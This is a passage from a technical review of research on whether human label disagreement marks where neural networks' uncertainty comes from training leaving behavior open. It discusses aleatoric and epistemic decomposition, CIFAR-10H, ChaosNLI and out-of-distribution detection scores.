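| 55/45 | 45/55 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 80/20 | 20/80 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.28 |
| 99/1 | 1/99 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |

All four groups have the same total uncertainty, so a developer who checks only that can't tell them apart. When every model outputs 50/50, training has settled the output, and another copy would presumably output 50/50 too. When half the models output 99/1 and the other half 1/99, the answer depends on which copy the developer uses.

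Counting only the models' top answers, as Singh and Pakrashi did in one of their measures for eight networks, can mislead. Half of the 55/45 group would answer "cat" and half "dog", exactly as in the 99/1 group, although every model in the 55/45 group gives the two labels nearly equal probability.

If disputed labels mark inputs where training leaves behavior open, human disagreement should predict the part of model uncertainty that comes from differences between models. This should also hold among inputs with similar average entropy. Otherwise, human disagreement might only be tracking images on which each model is uncertain.

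### Nineteen methods and one human measure

In the largest comparison, *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) tested whether any existing method produces separate scores for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. They implemented 19 methods and ran 18 of them on ImageNet, leaving out one that was unstable at that scale. Each method started from the same pre-trained ResNet50, and they repeated the final training with five seeds.

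Twelve of the methods, including MC dropout and deep ensembles of five networks, produce several predictions for each image, so the formula can split their uncertainty. Other methods output a single score, such as a prediction of the network's own loss.

They measured human disagreement by the entropy of each photograph's ImageNet-ReaL labels. This measure is slightly awkward because one photograph can have several acceptable labels. A picture of a laptop on a desk could have high entropy even if everyone agreed that "laptop" and "desk" were both right.

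| Rank correlation on ImageNet between | Result |
|---|---|
| Human disagreement and a method's best uncertainty score | 0.37 to 0.46 for almost all methods |
| Human disagreement and the difference between models | at most 0.45 |
| Average entropy and the between-model part | 0.78 to 0.99 |

The middle row is the most direct test. Mucsányi and colleagues measured how much models differ by their average Kullback-Leibler divergence from a central prediction, which is closely related to the between-model part of the formula. On CIFAR-10, the rank correlation between this measure and disagreement in the CIFAR-10H votes was at most 0.39. Human disagreement therefore predicts where models differ only weakly, accounting for at most about 15% of the variation in the ranking, and it predicts these differences no better than it predicts uncertainty in general.

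The last row makes even that modest link hard to interpret. Average entropy and the between-model part rise and fall together so closely that a correlation with one may come almost entirely from the other. A partial correlation can check for this. It measures the link between human disagreement $h$ and the between-model part $b$ while holding average entropy $a$ constant:

$$r_{hb \cdot a} = \frac{r_{hb} - r_{ha}\,r_{ab}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{ha}^2)(1 - r_{ab}^2)}}$$

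Suppose human disagreement correlates at 0.45 with average entropy and at 0.42 with the between-model part, and those two correlate at 0.9 with each other. Controlling for average entropy, the correlation between human disagreement and the between-model part is then only 0.04. With 0.78 instead of 0.9, it is 0.12. These inputs are hypothetical but in line with the reported ranges. They show that human disagreement could correlate moderately with differences between models, even if almost none of that correlation remains after accounting for average entropy.

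### Why ambiguity and model differences go together

Mucsányi and colleagues consider some of the overlap unavoidable. They argue that ImageNet has fewer training examples in regions with ambiguous images than in regions with clear ones. Networks would then have less data to learn from in the ambiguous regions, and separately trained copies would differ more there. They take the correlation of up to 0.45 between human disagreement and model differences as a measure of this unavoidable overlap, and conclude that the formula is at fault for the much higher correlations between the two estimates.

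Their explanation is plausible, but the evidence they cite is a summary of the label distributions. Such a summary can show that ambiguous images are a minority, but not how many similar images a network trained on.

Scarce data may not be the only cause, because the formula itself gives borderline images a larger between-model part. Take a problem with two classes, and let a model's score be the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of "cat". Suppose a new seed shifts the score slightly, by the same typical amount for every image. If $v$ is the variance of the score across models, the between-model part in bits is approximately

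$$I \approx \frac{p(1-p)\,v}{2\ln 2}$$

The factor $p(1-p)$ is 0.25 for an even split but only 0.0099 when the models are 99% sure. The between-model part is therefore about 25 times as large for the borderline image, even though training constrained the score equally well on both images. The between-model part would then correlate somewhat with human disagreement even if the disputed images were no rarer than the others.

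Average entropy is also an imperfect measure of the uncertainty that remains with unlimited data, because it can fall substantially as the training set grows. Mucsányi and colleagues trained deep ensembles on 10% of CIFAR-10 and on all of it. With the full set, the between-model part was 77% lower and average entropy was 64% lower. Much of the apparent ambiguity in the pictures therefore came from a shortage of training data.

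### Detecting corrupted images

Mucsányi and colleagues also tested how well each method detects unfamiliar inputs, which researchers often use as a test of epistemic uncertainty. They mixed ordinary ImageNet photographs with an equal number of photographs corrupted at severity level two of five, and measured how often a corrupted photograph got a higher uncertainty score than an ordinary one. An uninformative score would rank the corrupted photograph higher half the time.

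The Mahalanobis method was the best detector of unfamiliar images. It records the average position of each class in the network's internal features, then measures how far a new image lies from the nearest average. Its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with an ordinary network's uncertainty. They were unrelated to human disagreement, so on this evidence the votes did not help find the images it flagged.

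However, the Mahalanobis method had an unfair advantage. It was the only one trained on a mixture of ordinary and corrupted images, and the corruptions were the same types and level as in the test. At level three, deep ensembles and a version of them that needs less compute both overtook it, and at levels four and five it did worse than an ordinary network. It may have learned to recognize particular corruptions more than unfamiliar images in general.

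The split formula did poorly on this test. For almost every method, average entropy detected the corrupted images better than the between-model part did, and the between-model part predicted human disagreement surprisingly well. Both results contradict the usual interpretation of the two quantities. *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) cites two other studies in which aleatoric scores were also the better detectors.

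Corruption may partly explain this result, since blurring a photograph destroys information as well as making it unusual. A blurred cat can be hard to tell from a dog, and average entropy should rise when it is. Mucsányi and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, and used the human labels only up to corruption level two because stronger corruption might have changed how people voted. A sharp photograph of something unfamiliar would be a better test, because it would be unusual without having lost information.

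### Faces that annotators found easy

An earlier study of facial expressions found no link between human disagreement and the between-model part. Ghandeharioun, Eoff and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing Sources of Uncertainty to Proxy Calibration*, trained a network on FER+ and used MC dropout to get many predictions for each face. They measured human disagreement as the chance that two randomly drawn votes for the same face differ:

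$$d = 1 - \sum_{c} p_c^2$$

where $p_c$ is the share of votes for expression $c$. A face with seven votes for surprise and three for fear would score 0.42.

Average entropy correlated with this measure (Pearson r = 0.30), but the between-model part showed almost no correlation (r = −0.03). The test used about 3,600 faces, enough to rule out all but a very small linear relationship between the between-model part and this measure for this network.

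The faces with the highest between-model uncertainty included people with dark skin, a face turned to one side and a very brightly lit photograph. Annotators agreed almost perfectly on some of these faces, and every annotator labeled the turned face "neutral". Ghandeharioun and colleagues think the uncertainty arose because the network first learned to recognize faces from data made up mostly of white celebrities. This explanation rests on a handful of extreme cases and needs a larger test, but the cases are what one would expect if training leaves a network's behavior open on rare kinds of face whose expressions are just as clear to people.

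This result may differ from the correlations of up to 0.45 on ImageNet for several reasons. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used Pearson correlation, which can miss a relationship when most values are close to zero. They also trained on soft labels, which, unlike hard labels, can give the network an even split as its target for a disputed face. A network that has learned to output that split can give nearly the same output whichever parts dropout removes, so its average entropy will be high and the between-model part of its uncertainty low.

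MC dropout is also a limited test of underspecification. All its predictions come from one trained network, so they can't show what a different seed would have produced. Retraining with different seeds is better, but even 50 copies cover only a few of the possible solutions. Differences between the copies show that training left some behavior open, but the copies could agree even where other solutions would differ. D'Amour and colleagues call their own method conservative for this reason.

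### Newer evidence from text

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* found that 13 language models disagreed with one another substantially more on texts where human coders disagreed. This fits the pattern for images. But the models came from different developers and differed in design and training data, as well as in chance events during training. They might disagree about a text because they learned from different material, even if retraining any one of them would produce the same answer. The same caution applies to Singh and Pakrashi's eight networks, which came from three design families.

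Inoshita and Ueno (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, stayed closer to a single training setup. They used GoEmotions, a set of Reddit comments, each labeled by three to five people using 28 emotion categories. They kept the language model RoBERTa fixed and trained only a final layer on top. Their method saves 30 versions of this layer from one long training run that repeatedly moves away from a solution and settles again.

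They compared average entropy with annotator disagreement for 23 of the emotions. The rank correlation was 0.49 with soft labels and 0.56 with hard labels. For a conventional ensemble of five separately trained layers, it was 0.29 and 0.36. These figures are imprecise because they rest on only 23 emotions, and the 95% interval around 0.49 runs from 0.10 to 0.78. The comparison is also across emotions rather than individual comments. Because it uses only average entropy, it can't show whether the versions differed more on the disputed emotions.

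### Are the two kinds of uncertainty really separate?

Some researchers think results like these reflect a problem with the concepts as well as the methods. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, list seven schools of thought about aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty and show that these schools conflict even in a very simple case.

In their example, a model must estimate the probability that an answer is "yes". After training, only two candidates remain, a probability of 0 and a probability of 1. This is an extreme version of the group split between 99/1 and 1/99. Epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement between the remaining candidates, but close to its minimum if it depends on how many remain, because training has ruled out all but two. A third school measures epistemic uncertainty by how far an input lies from the training data, so its answer would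 depend on what data were nearby.

Disagreement is the most useful of these definitions for telling whether training has determined a model's behavior. Even with only two candidates left, the behavior is still open if they give opposite answers and chance decides between them.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as aleatoric uncertainty. If someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, some error will remain however much data they collect. Some researchers count this error as aleatoric because no straight line can avoid it, while others don't because a curve could avoid it.

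*Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) makes a similar point about a coin toss. People normally treat the result as random, but someone who knew the exact physical state of the coin could predict it better than chance. Whether the uncertainty is aleatoric therefore depends on what the analysis includes.

*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) describes a recent defense of the division that accepts this dependence. The defense holds that the terms are meaningful once researchers state what is allowed to change, such as the amount of data, the information about each input or the type of model. For example, disagreement about the tiny CIFAR-10H photographs would be epistemic for a developer who can get the originals. This seems a reasonable way to keep the terms, but it means a vote split alone doesn't establish which kind of uncertainty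 is present.

### What votes can and can't stand in for

Mucsányi and colleagues treat the entropy of human labels as the true aleatoric uncertainty of an image. Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) question that practice in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, arguing that the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" have come to cover several different quantities. These include a model's uncertainty, how far that uncertainty would fall with more data, the quality of the model's predictions, and the spread of the data used to judge them. Human votes measure the spread of the data.

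An example in bits shows how far these can differ. Suppose annotators split 60–40 between cat and dog, and a model gives cat 90%.

| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| Model's uncertainty (entropy of 90/10) | 0.47 |
| Spread of the votes (entropy of 60/40) | 0.97 |
| Model's expected loss on a randomly drawn vote | 1.42 |
| Part of that loss due to not matching the votes | 0.45 |

None of these figures measures how much the model's uncertainty would change with more training data. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that average entropy only estimates the uncertainty that would remain, that the between-model part only estimates the uncertainty that would disappear, and that both estimates can be very inaccurate when data are limited. They show this with simple models for which they could calculate the right answer. They also think this inaccuracy explains why Mucsányi and colleagues found the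 two estimates so closely linked.

Votes are an especially doubtful standard when a network trains on labels from another source. The deer photograph in CIFAR-10H has the official label "deer", but only 26% of the annotators chose it. If a network trained on unlimited official labels, the probability it gave "deer" for such a picture would approach the share of similar pictures officially labeled "deer". That share could be much higher than 26%, because the official labels need not contain the mistakes annotators make about blurry animals. The votes would then overstate the remaining uncertainty.

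If the training labels are a random sample of human answers, the votes are a much better standard. *JUCAL* (2026) explains that a model that had learned the exact probability of each label would have no epistemic uncertainty, even if the labels were evenly split. Copies of a model that had all learned to output 50/50 for the parachute sentence in ChaosNLI would have nothing more to learn about how people label it.

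More data may also fail to settle what training has left open. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that epistemic uncertainty can't always be both the between-model part of uncertainty and the part that disappears with more training data. In its constructed example, all of the uncertainty lies between models, and no amount of data from the same source reduces it, but a single observation of another kind removes it completely.

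Suppose every cow in a training set stands on grass and every camel on sand. A network could learn to tell them apart by the animal or by the ground, and either way it would do equally well on more photographs from the same source. But networks trained on this set might disagree about a cow on a beach, with some confidently answering "cow" and others "camel". Adding a few labeled cows on sand to the training set might settle which feature the networks learn to use, but adding a million more cows on grass wouldn't. Annotators would agree on the label of every photograph, including the cow on the beach, so label disagreement wouldn't show where the networks differ.

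## Are disputed items near a class boundary, rare, or both?

Most disputed items could pass for either of two related classes, at least as the annotators saw them. There is much less evidence on whether they are rare, because researchers have mostly compared annotators' votes with measures of how hard an item is for a model, and an item can be hard for reasons other than rarity.

### Two classes on a line

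A small example shows how closeness to a boundary differs from rarity. Suppose each item is a single number $x$ and belongs to one of two equally common classes. Values in the left class follow a bell curve around −2, values in the right class follow one around +2, and both curves have a standard deviation of 1. The density of items at $x$, and the chance that an item there belongs to the right class, are

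$$p(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\varphi(x+2) + \tfrac{1}{2}\varphi(x-2), \qquad P(\text{right} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-4x}}$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard bell curve.

| Position | Density relative to a class center | Chance of the right class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.27 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.62 | 98.2% |
| 2 (class center) | 1 | 99.97% |
| 3.62 | 0.27 | over 99.99% |
| 6 | 0.0003 | over 99.99% |

At 0, the two labels are equally likely, although items there are still about a quarter as common as at a class center. Items at 6 are some 3,000 times rarer than at the center, yet their label is almost certain. Items at 3.62 are as common as items at 0, but people would disagree only about those at 0. In this example, boundary items are moderately rare, and the rarest items aren't disputed.

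Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz (2023), in *Unified uncertainty calibration*, separate the same two quantities for images. They link aleatoric uncertainty to the probability of each label given the input, and epistemic uncertainty to how unusual the input is. For a classifier of cows and camels, a photo too blurry to tell which animal is in it has aleatoric uncertainty, and a picture of a screwdriver has epistemic uncertainty.

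They also warn that a network's highest raw score is a poor measure of unfamiliarity, because it often grows as inputs move away from the training data. The same thing happens on the line, where the log-odds of the right-hand class are $4x$, which is 8 at the class center and 24 at position 6. A classifier that had learned the correct probabilities would therefore be most confident about the rarest items.

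Boundary items are rarer when the classes are farther apart. Items at the midpoint are slightly more common than items at a class center when the centers are at −1 and +1, but 45 times rarer when the centers are at −3 and +3.

The example also assumes that both classes are equally spread out. If the right class has a standard deviation of 2, a second boundary appears at about −6.3, on the far side of the left class. An item there can be both disputed and rare, because it is equally likely to belong to either class and is about 6,000 times rarer than an item at the left class's center.

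Finally, votes in the example follow the true probabilities, but real annotators use knowledge from outside the dataset. They may have seen many hairless cats even if the training set has only one.

### Votes split between similar classes

If disputed items lie near boundaries, their votes should split between classes that resemble each other. In CIFAR-10H, annotators mostly confuse similar pairs, such as cat and dog or deer and horse. Hechinger and colleagues used the votes to estimate a position for each image, and the animal classes separated clearly from the vehicles. On the FER+ faces, Singh and Pakrashi found that the networks' predictions split largely between the same pairs of expressions as people's votes.

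An earlier experiment suggests the same. Ho-Phuoc (2018), in *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans*, had six students classify each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. All six were right on 7,929 images, and none was right on 29. After looking through those 29, Ho-Phuoc thought the difficulty came from confusion between categories, such as cat and dog, rather than blur or noise.

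But an even split doesn't mark the exact boundary, because annotators can favor one of two similar classes. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* found that the CIFAR-N annotators chose "automobile" more readily than "truck" and "horse" more readily than "deer", although the true classes were equal in size. On the line, annotators who assumed the right-hand class was twice as common as the left-hand one would split 67–33 in its favor at the true midpoint.

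For text, the nearest equivalent to the cat and dog classes is entailment and neutral. A hypothesis that is likely but not certain falls between the two, and Jiang and de Marneffe found that such hypotheses were the most common cause of disagreement in the items they read.

Some disputed text items are borderline only in the loose sense that more than one label is defensible. The ChaosNLI item about an apology, for example, received mostly entailment and contradiction votes and few neutral ones. Neutral lies between entailment and contradiction on a scale of likelihood, so a hypothesis of borderline likelihood shouldn't produce that split. The split makes more sense if the sentence has two readings, each with a fairly clear answer.

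### Poor pictures of ordinary objects

People can also disagree about an object that is neither rare nor between classes, because the picture of it is bad. To put this on the line, suppose blur adds a random error with standard deviation $s$ to each item's position, and annotators see only the blurred position $z$. The log-odds of the right class shrink from $4z$ to

$$\frac{4z}{1+s^2}$$

A sharp item at +2 has a 99.97% probability of belonging to the right class. For an item that appears at +2, that probability is only 83% if $s$ is 2 and 69% if $s$ is 3. The object may still be a typical member of its class.

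Singh and Pakrashi attribute the disagreement in CIFAR-10H to both boundary cases and low-quality pictures, but don't estimate how much comes from each. Peterson and colleagues chose these images partly because they include both. Collins and colleagues say that the smooth enlargement they used to display the tiny pictures makes them less ambiguous, so the disagreement depends partly on how the pictures are displayed.

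The classes that share the votes don't show whether annotators disagreed because of low resolution or because the object really resembles another class. Shrinking a photograph of a deer may erase its antlers but leave a four-legged outline, so annotators will hesitate between deer, horse and dog but not truck. A sharp photograph of a deer that really looks like a horse could get similar votes. This also weakens Ho-Phuoc's reading of the 29 hardest images. Ho-Phuoc acknowledges that low resolution makes people more likely to confuse deer with horses, and expects people would have done better with larger pictures.

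One could test this by showing one group of annotators the tiny pictures and another group larger versions of the same photographs. If the disagreement disappeared with the larger versions, picture quality would be the cause. Nobody appears to have published this comparison for CIFAR-10H.

Poor image quality also affects people and networks to different degrees. Ho-Phuoc added light random noise to the test images, and the best network's accuracy fell from 97% to 61%. A person who labeled 1,000 of the noisy images got 90% right, compared with the students' average of 94% on the clean ones. This is only one person's result, but it suggests that an image can become poor enough to mislead a network well before people start to disagree about it.

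### Is a hard example a rare one?

Rarity is hard to measure for photographs and sentences, so researchers have mostly measured how hard each example is for a model. One approach uses *training dynamics*, or how a model's output for an example changes during training. *Dataset Cartography* (Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2020) records the probability that the model gives the correct label after each pass through the training data. The average of these probabilities is the example's *confidence*, and their standard deviation is its *variability*. An example with probabilities of 0.2, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.8 has a confidence of 0.55 and high variability, while one that stays at 0.55 has the same confidence and no variability.

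On SNLI, annotators agreed more on examples where the model had high confidence, and variability added little information about agreement once confidence was known. This is a little surprising, since one might expect people to disagree on the examples where a model wavers.

A second measure asks how much an input helps a model find the correct label. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, train one model with the text and another without it, then compare the probabilities they give the correct label $y$:

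$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 q_{\text{with text}}(y) - \log_2 q_{\text{without text}}(y)$$

PVI stands for pointwise V-information. If a model that doesn't get the text gives each of three labels a probability of one-third, and a model that gets the text gives the correct label 90%, the PVI is 1.43 bits. If the model with the text gives the correct label 10%, the PVI is −1.74 bits, which means the text lowered the probability of the correct label. On SNLI, different training runs of BERT produced very similar PVI scores (a correlation above 0.87), so chance in training explains little of which items are hard for this model.

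Average PVI rises with the share of SNLI annotators who chose the official label. Ethayarajh and colleagues report a Pearson correlation of at least 0.75 between PVI and human judgments of difficulty, but the evidence they show is a plot of these averages. Averages can rise steadily even when individual items vary a lot, so the correlation across individual items may be weaker.

Their list of the hardest SNLI items shows that an item's difficulty reveals little about its cause, and at least two of the items are not borderline cases. In one, the premise describes a woman laughing, and the item is hard because the hypothesis that she isn't laughing is wrongly labeled "entailment". In the other, the premise describes women enjoying a game of table tennis, and the hypothesis is that they are playing ping pong. The label "entailment" is clearly correct, but giving BERT the text made it roughly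 400 times less likely to choose that label.

### How deep in the network the answer settles

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, come closest to separating the reasons why an image is hard. After each layer of the network, they find the 30 training images whose representations are most similar to the image's and take their most common label. The *prediction depth* is the earliest layer from which this label always matches the network's final answer. Harder images have greater prediction depths.

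Prediction depth correlates at −0.70 with the output margin, the gap between the network's two highest raw scores. Images with greater prediction depth therefore tend to lie closer to the network's boundary between classes.

An image's depth can differ depending on whether the network trained on it. Baldock and colleagues use this difference to distinguish four extreme types of image, which they illustrate with the CIFAR-10 class "bird".

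| Type | Depth when held out | Depth when trained on | Typical birds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Low | Low | Small garden birds |
| Looks like a different class | Low | High | Birds flying against a blue background, like airplanes |
| Ambiguous unless the label is given | High | Low | Ostriches |
| Ambiguous | High | High | Unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird |

The last type includes both unclear photographs and rare kinds of bird. People would probably disagree about the unclear photographs but agree about many of the rare birds, so even a strong correlation between prediction depth and votes wouldn't show that disputed images are rare. Predictions for this type can also depend heavily on the random seed, which fits the finding that separately trained networks may differ on images that people find easy.

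The ostrich type isn't necessarily ambiguous to people either. For the 100 clearest examples of it across CIFAR-10, the full network was right only 25% of the time, but the labels of the nearest training images after the fourth layer were right 98% of the time. The selection probably explains part of that gap, since an image belongs to this type only if its early neighbors match its label when the network has trained on it. Still, the images held enough information for a correct answer, which the later layers overrode.

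Baldock and colleagues judged by eye whether these images looked confusing. They also calculated prediction depths for the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, which all have human votes in CIFAR-10H, so comparing the depths with the votes would be straightforward.

Two scores come from training many networks on different random parts of the data. The *consistency score* is the share of networks that classify an example correctly when it was not in their training data. The *memorization score* is how much more often networks classify the example correctly when they have trained on it. The memorization score comes closer to measuring rarity, because a network has to memorize an example that it can't classify from similar ones, but wrong labels also raise the score. There appears to be no published correlation between either score and the votes in CIFAR-10H or ChaosNLI.

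### Eleven measures against the ChaosNLI votes

The most thorough comparison for text is by Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025), in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*. They calculated 11 measures of difficulty for 1,000 SNLI items and 1,000 MNLI items from ChaosNLI. They used one group of 24 BERT versions and another of five language models with about a billion parameters each, trained separately on five different parts of the data. The table gives rank correlations with vote entropy for five of the measures.

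| Measure of difficulty | SNLI, BERT group | SNLI, larger models | MNLI, BERT group | MNLI, larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the models' predicted labels | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.16 |
| Average predictive entropy | 0.39 | 0.28 | −0.01 | 0.13 |
| Share of models that are wrong | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Layer at which the correct answer settles | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Low confidence during training | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.11 | 0.18 |

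The last row shows the confidence measure from *Dataset Cartography*, reversed so that higher values mean harder items. The row above it shows prediction depth, adapted to language models. Both measures capture some of the human disagreement on SNLI but very little on MNLI.

These correlations probably understate the relationship in ordinary text, because the SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI leave out most of the clear items. If that selection halved the spread of human disagreement, the correlation of 0.44 would be about 0.70 across all items, and 0.18 would be about 0.34. The halving is only a guess, but the correlations need some correction before we can conclude that difficulty and disagreement are only weakly related.

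Another problem has the opposite effect. The last three measures depend on whether models choose the majority label, and that label is unreliable when the vote is close. A closely split item can therefore look difficult even if the models had no trouble with it, which may explain some of these measures' advantage.

Models failed more often on disputed items. When an SNLI item that most of the BERT group got wrong was compared with one that most got right, the first had drawn more human disagreement 72% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The figure for the larger models on SNLI was 67%, and the figures for the two groups on MNLI were 58% and 61%. Mickus and colleagues also found a small set of items that most models got wrong even though people largely agreed on them.

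Measures of how difficult an item is for a model also conflict with one another. Those that use the correct label correlate with each other at 0.9 or more, but on items that most models get wrong, they tend to move in the opposite direction from measures that ignore the label. When a model is confidently wrong, its low predictive entropy makes the item look easy, while its wrong answer makes the item look hard.

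Mickus and colleagues then trained models on DynaSent, a set of sentences with five votes each on whether the sentiment is positive, negative or neutral. Training on the vote shares instead of majority labels raised the correlation between disagreement and low confidence during training from 0.14 to 0.15 in the BERT group and from 0.19 to 0.23 in the larger models. Five votes measure disagreement noisily, which must lower all these correlations.

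### Clear to people, hard for networks

In Ho-Phuoc's data, over a third of the best network's errors were on images that all six students got right. The network made about 304 mistakes on the whole test set, and about 108 of them were on these 7,929 images, where its accuracy was 98.64%. Its error rate was still about seven times higher on the remaining images (9.5% compared with 1.4%), so human difficulty was a useful warning of error for this network. But human difficulty can't explain the 108 mistakes, and Ho-Phuoc didn't test whether those images were unusual.

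Medical text shows a similar gap. *Predicting Annotation Difficulty to Improve Task Routing and Model Performance* (2019) asked crowd workers to mark descriptions of patients, treatments and outcomes. It defined each training sentence's difficulty by how well the crowd's labels matched a model's predictions. This score correlated only weakly with agreement among the workers (0.30 to 0.34). Workers who lack medical knowledge can presumably agree on a wrong answer, which would hide the difficulty.

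Response times might show difficulty that votes don't. *Human and AI Perceptual Differences in Image Classification Errors* (2023) measured human difficulty on CIFAR-10H by both vote entropy and average seconds spent per image, and found that grouping images by human difficulty gave different groups from grouping them by machine difficulty. An image that everyone labels correctly but slowly might be a clear picture of something unusual, but it might also be small or cluttered, so a slow response alone wouldn't prove that an image is rare.

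Psychologists have a more direct measure called *typicality ratings*, in which people judge how good an example of its class something is. Most people would rate a robin as a more typical bird than an ostrich while agreeing that both are birds. Such ratings for the CIFAR-10H images would show whether the disputed ones are also atypical, but no one seems to have published this comparison.

Ratings would still measure what is unusual to people, which may differ from what is unusual in the training data. To measure how unusual an image is relative to the training data, researchers could calculate each test image's average distance from its nearest training images and correlate that distance with vote entropy, comparing only images at a similar distance from the class boundary. In the closest existing result, from ImageNet, a distance-based score was unrelated to human disagreement, but that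 score came from a method tuned to detect corrupted pictures.

The choice of features would matter in such a test. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz point out that classifiers tend to discard details that aren't needed to tell the classes apart, even though those details may be what makes an input unusual. A network trained to separate cats from dogs could ignore fur, and a hairless cat would then look ordinary when measured by distance in the network's features.

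## Does human disagreement pick out inputs unlike the training data?

Human disagreement is a poor guide to which inputs are unlike the training data, because people can disagree about kinds of input that are common in that data and agree about kinds that are absent from it. Disagreement does tend to rise when whatever makes an input unusual also hides information, as heavy blur does.

### Four combinations

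People may agree or disagree about an input, and training may fix the model's behavior on it or leave that behavior open.

| | Training fixes the model's behavior | Training leaves it open |
|---|---|---|
| **People agree** | A clear photograph of an ordinary car | A picture with the shape of a cat and the texture of elephant skin |
| **People disagree** | An ambiguous digit, for a model that has seen many like it with mixed labels | A heavily distorted photograph, for a model trained on sharp ones |

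If disagreement reliably marked open behavior, almost every input would resemble the car or the distorted photograph. The digit and the cat are exceptions, because someone relying on the votes would wrongly expect open behavior on the digit and miss it on the cat.

The votes on a picture also don't depend on which model later classifies it, but its novelty does. An ambiguous digit is familiar to a model trained on many such digits and new to one trained only on clear digits. The votes are the same in both cases, so they can't correctly measure novelty for both models.

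A novel input also doesn't always make a model uncertain. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, illustrate this with a model that has only two possible rules to learn. For example, if the rules are "double the input" and "triple the input", a few examples between 1 and 10 settle which is right, and the model is then certain about an input of 1,000, far from all its data. They also analyzed extremely wide neural networks and found that, with common designs, the networks' uncertainty didn't reflect where the training data lay.

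### Ambiguous digits and pictures of clothes

Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, trained networks on ordinary handwritten digits mixed with generated digits that had more than one plausible label. They then tested the networks on pictures of clothes. The ambiguous digits had uncertain labels but were familiar from training, while the clothes were entirely new.

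Predictive entropy was high for the ambiguous digits and low for the clear ones. For the clothes it could be high, low or anything in between, so it was no use for recognizing them. To do that, the researchers used *feature density*. After training, they fitted a bell-shaped distribution to each class's internal features, and then calculated how common a new image's features $z$ were:

$$q(z) = \sum_y q(y)\,q(z \mid y)$$

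Here $q(y)$ is the share of training images in class $y$, and $q(z \mid y)$ is the density of features $z$ within that class. The clothes had much lower densities than the digits, with no overlap. But density did not separate the ambiguous digits from the clear ones. The other score did, but it did not separate the clothes from the digits.

Feature density worked only with some network designs. In two older designs, some images of clothes had the same internal features as images of digits, and the densities overlapped. Mukhoti and colleagues avoided this with a design that keeps different inputs apart as they pass through the layers.

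They also proved that a single network's entropy can be misleading about novelty. If a group of models has the same total uncertainty on two inputs, but more of it comes from disagreement between the models on one input, the models' average entropy must be lower on that input. At least one model is therefore more confident about that input than about the other, and a developer who has only that model would get no warning from its entropy.

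The difference matters when developers choose which images to label. The researchers started with 20 labeled digits and repeatedly added the five most uncertain images from a pool of 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. When they measured uncertainty by feature density, the network reached 70% accuracy with 240 labeled images. When they used entropy, accuracy peaked at about 50%, because they kept adding ambiguous digits that did little to improve the network.

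Standard tests can hide this problem. A common measure is the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar one, entropy had an AUROC of 0.94 and feature density 0.98. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that entropy does well when few of the familiar images are ambiguous, because high entropy then usually means that an image is novel.

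Both scores did much worse on ImageNet-O, a set of photographs of things outside ImageNet's usual classes, chosen because they fool a standard network. For ResNet-50, the AUROC was 0.51 for entropy, 0.55 for the between-model part and 0.59 for feature density.

### Sixteen detectors and four kinds of difficult image

Weiss, García Gómez and Tonella (2022), in *Generating and Detecting True Ambiguity*, looked for ambiguous digits among the 300 MNIST test images with the highest predictive entropy. They judged only 18 to be possibly ambiguous. Some of the others were clear digits that were hard for the network to classify, and some weren't valid digits.

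They therefore generated their own images. For each pair of classes, such as 0 and 7, they trained networks to compress images into points and turn points back into images. Points between the two classes' clusters produced images that combined features of both.

Networks trained only on clear digits ranked the two intended classes first and second for 32% of the ambiguous test digits. Adding 20,000 ambiguous digits to the training set raised this to 95%, while accuracy on clear digits fell by less than half a percentage point. The networks had learned to classify the ambiguous digits even though the digits were just as ambiguous as before.

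Weiss and colleagues then compared 16 uncertainty scores, using networks trained on both clear and ambiguous digits. The table gives the AUROC for four of the scores. Adversarial images contain small changes designed to fool a network, and images of the "wrong kind" are pictures of clothing.

| Score | Ambiguous | Adversarial | Corrupted | Wrong kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0.97 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
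| Between-model part, 20 networks | 0.84 | not tested | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| Distance from training images (MDSA) | 0.31 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.98 |
| Failure to reconstruct the image | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.00 |

Entropy was best at finding ambiguous digits, and distance was among the best at finding unfamiliar images. The 0.31 figure means ambiguous digits usually looked more typical of the training data than clear ones did, perhaps because generated images vary less than real handwriting. This fits the ImageNet result, where a similar distance score was unrelated to human votes. Unlike the ImageNet score, the distance score here used only the ordinary training set.

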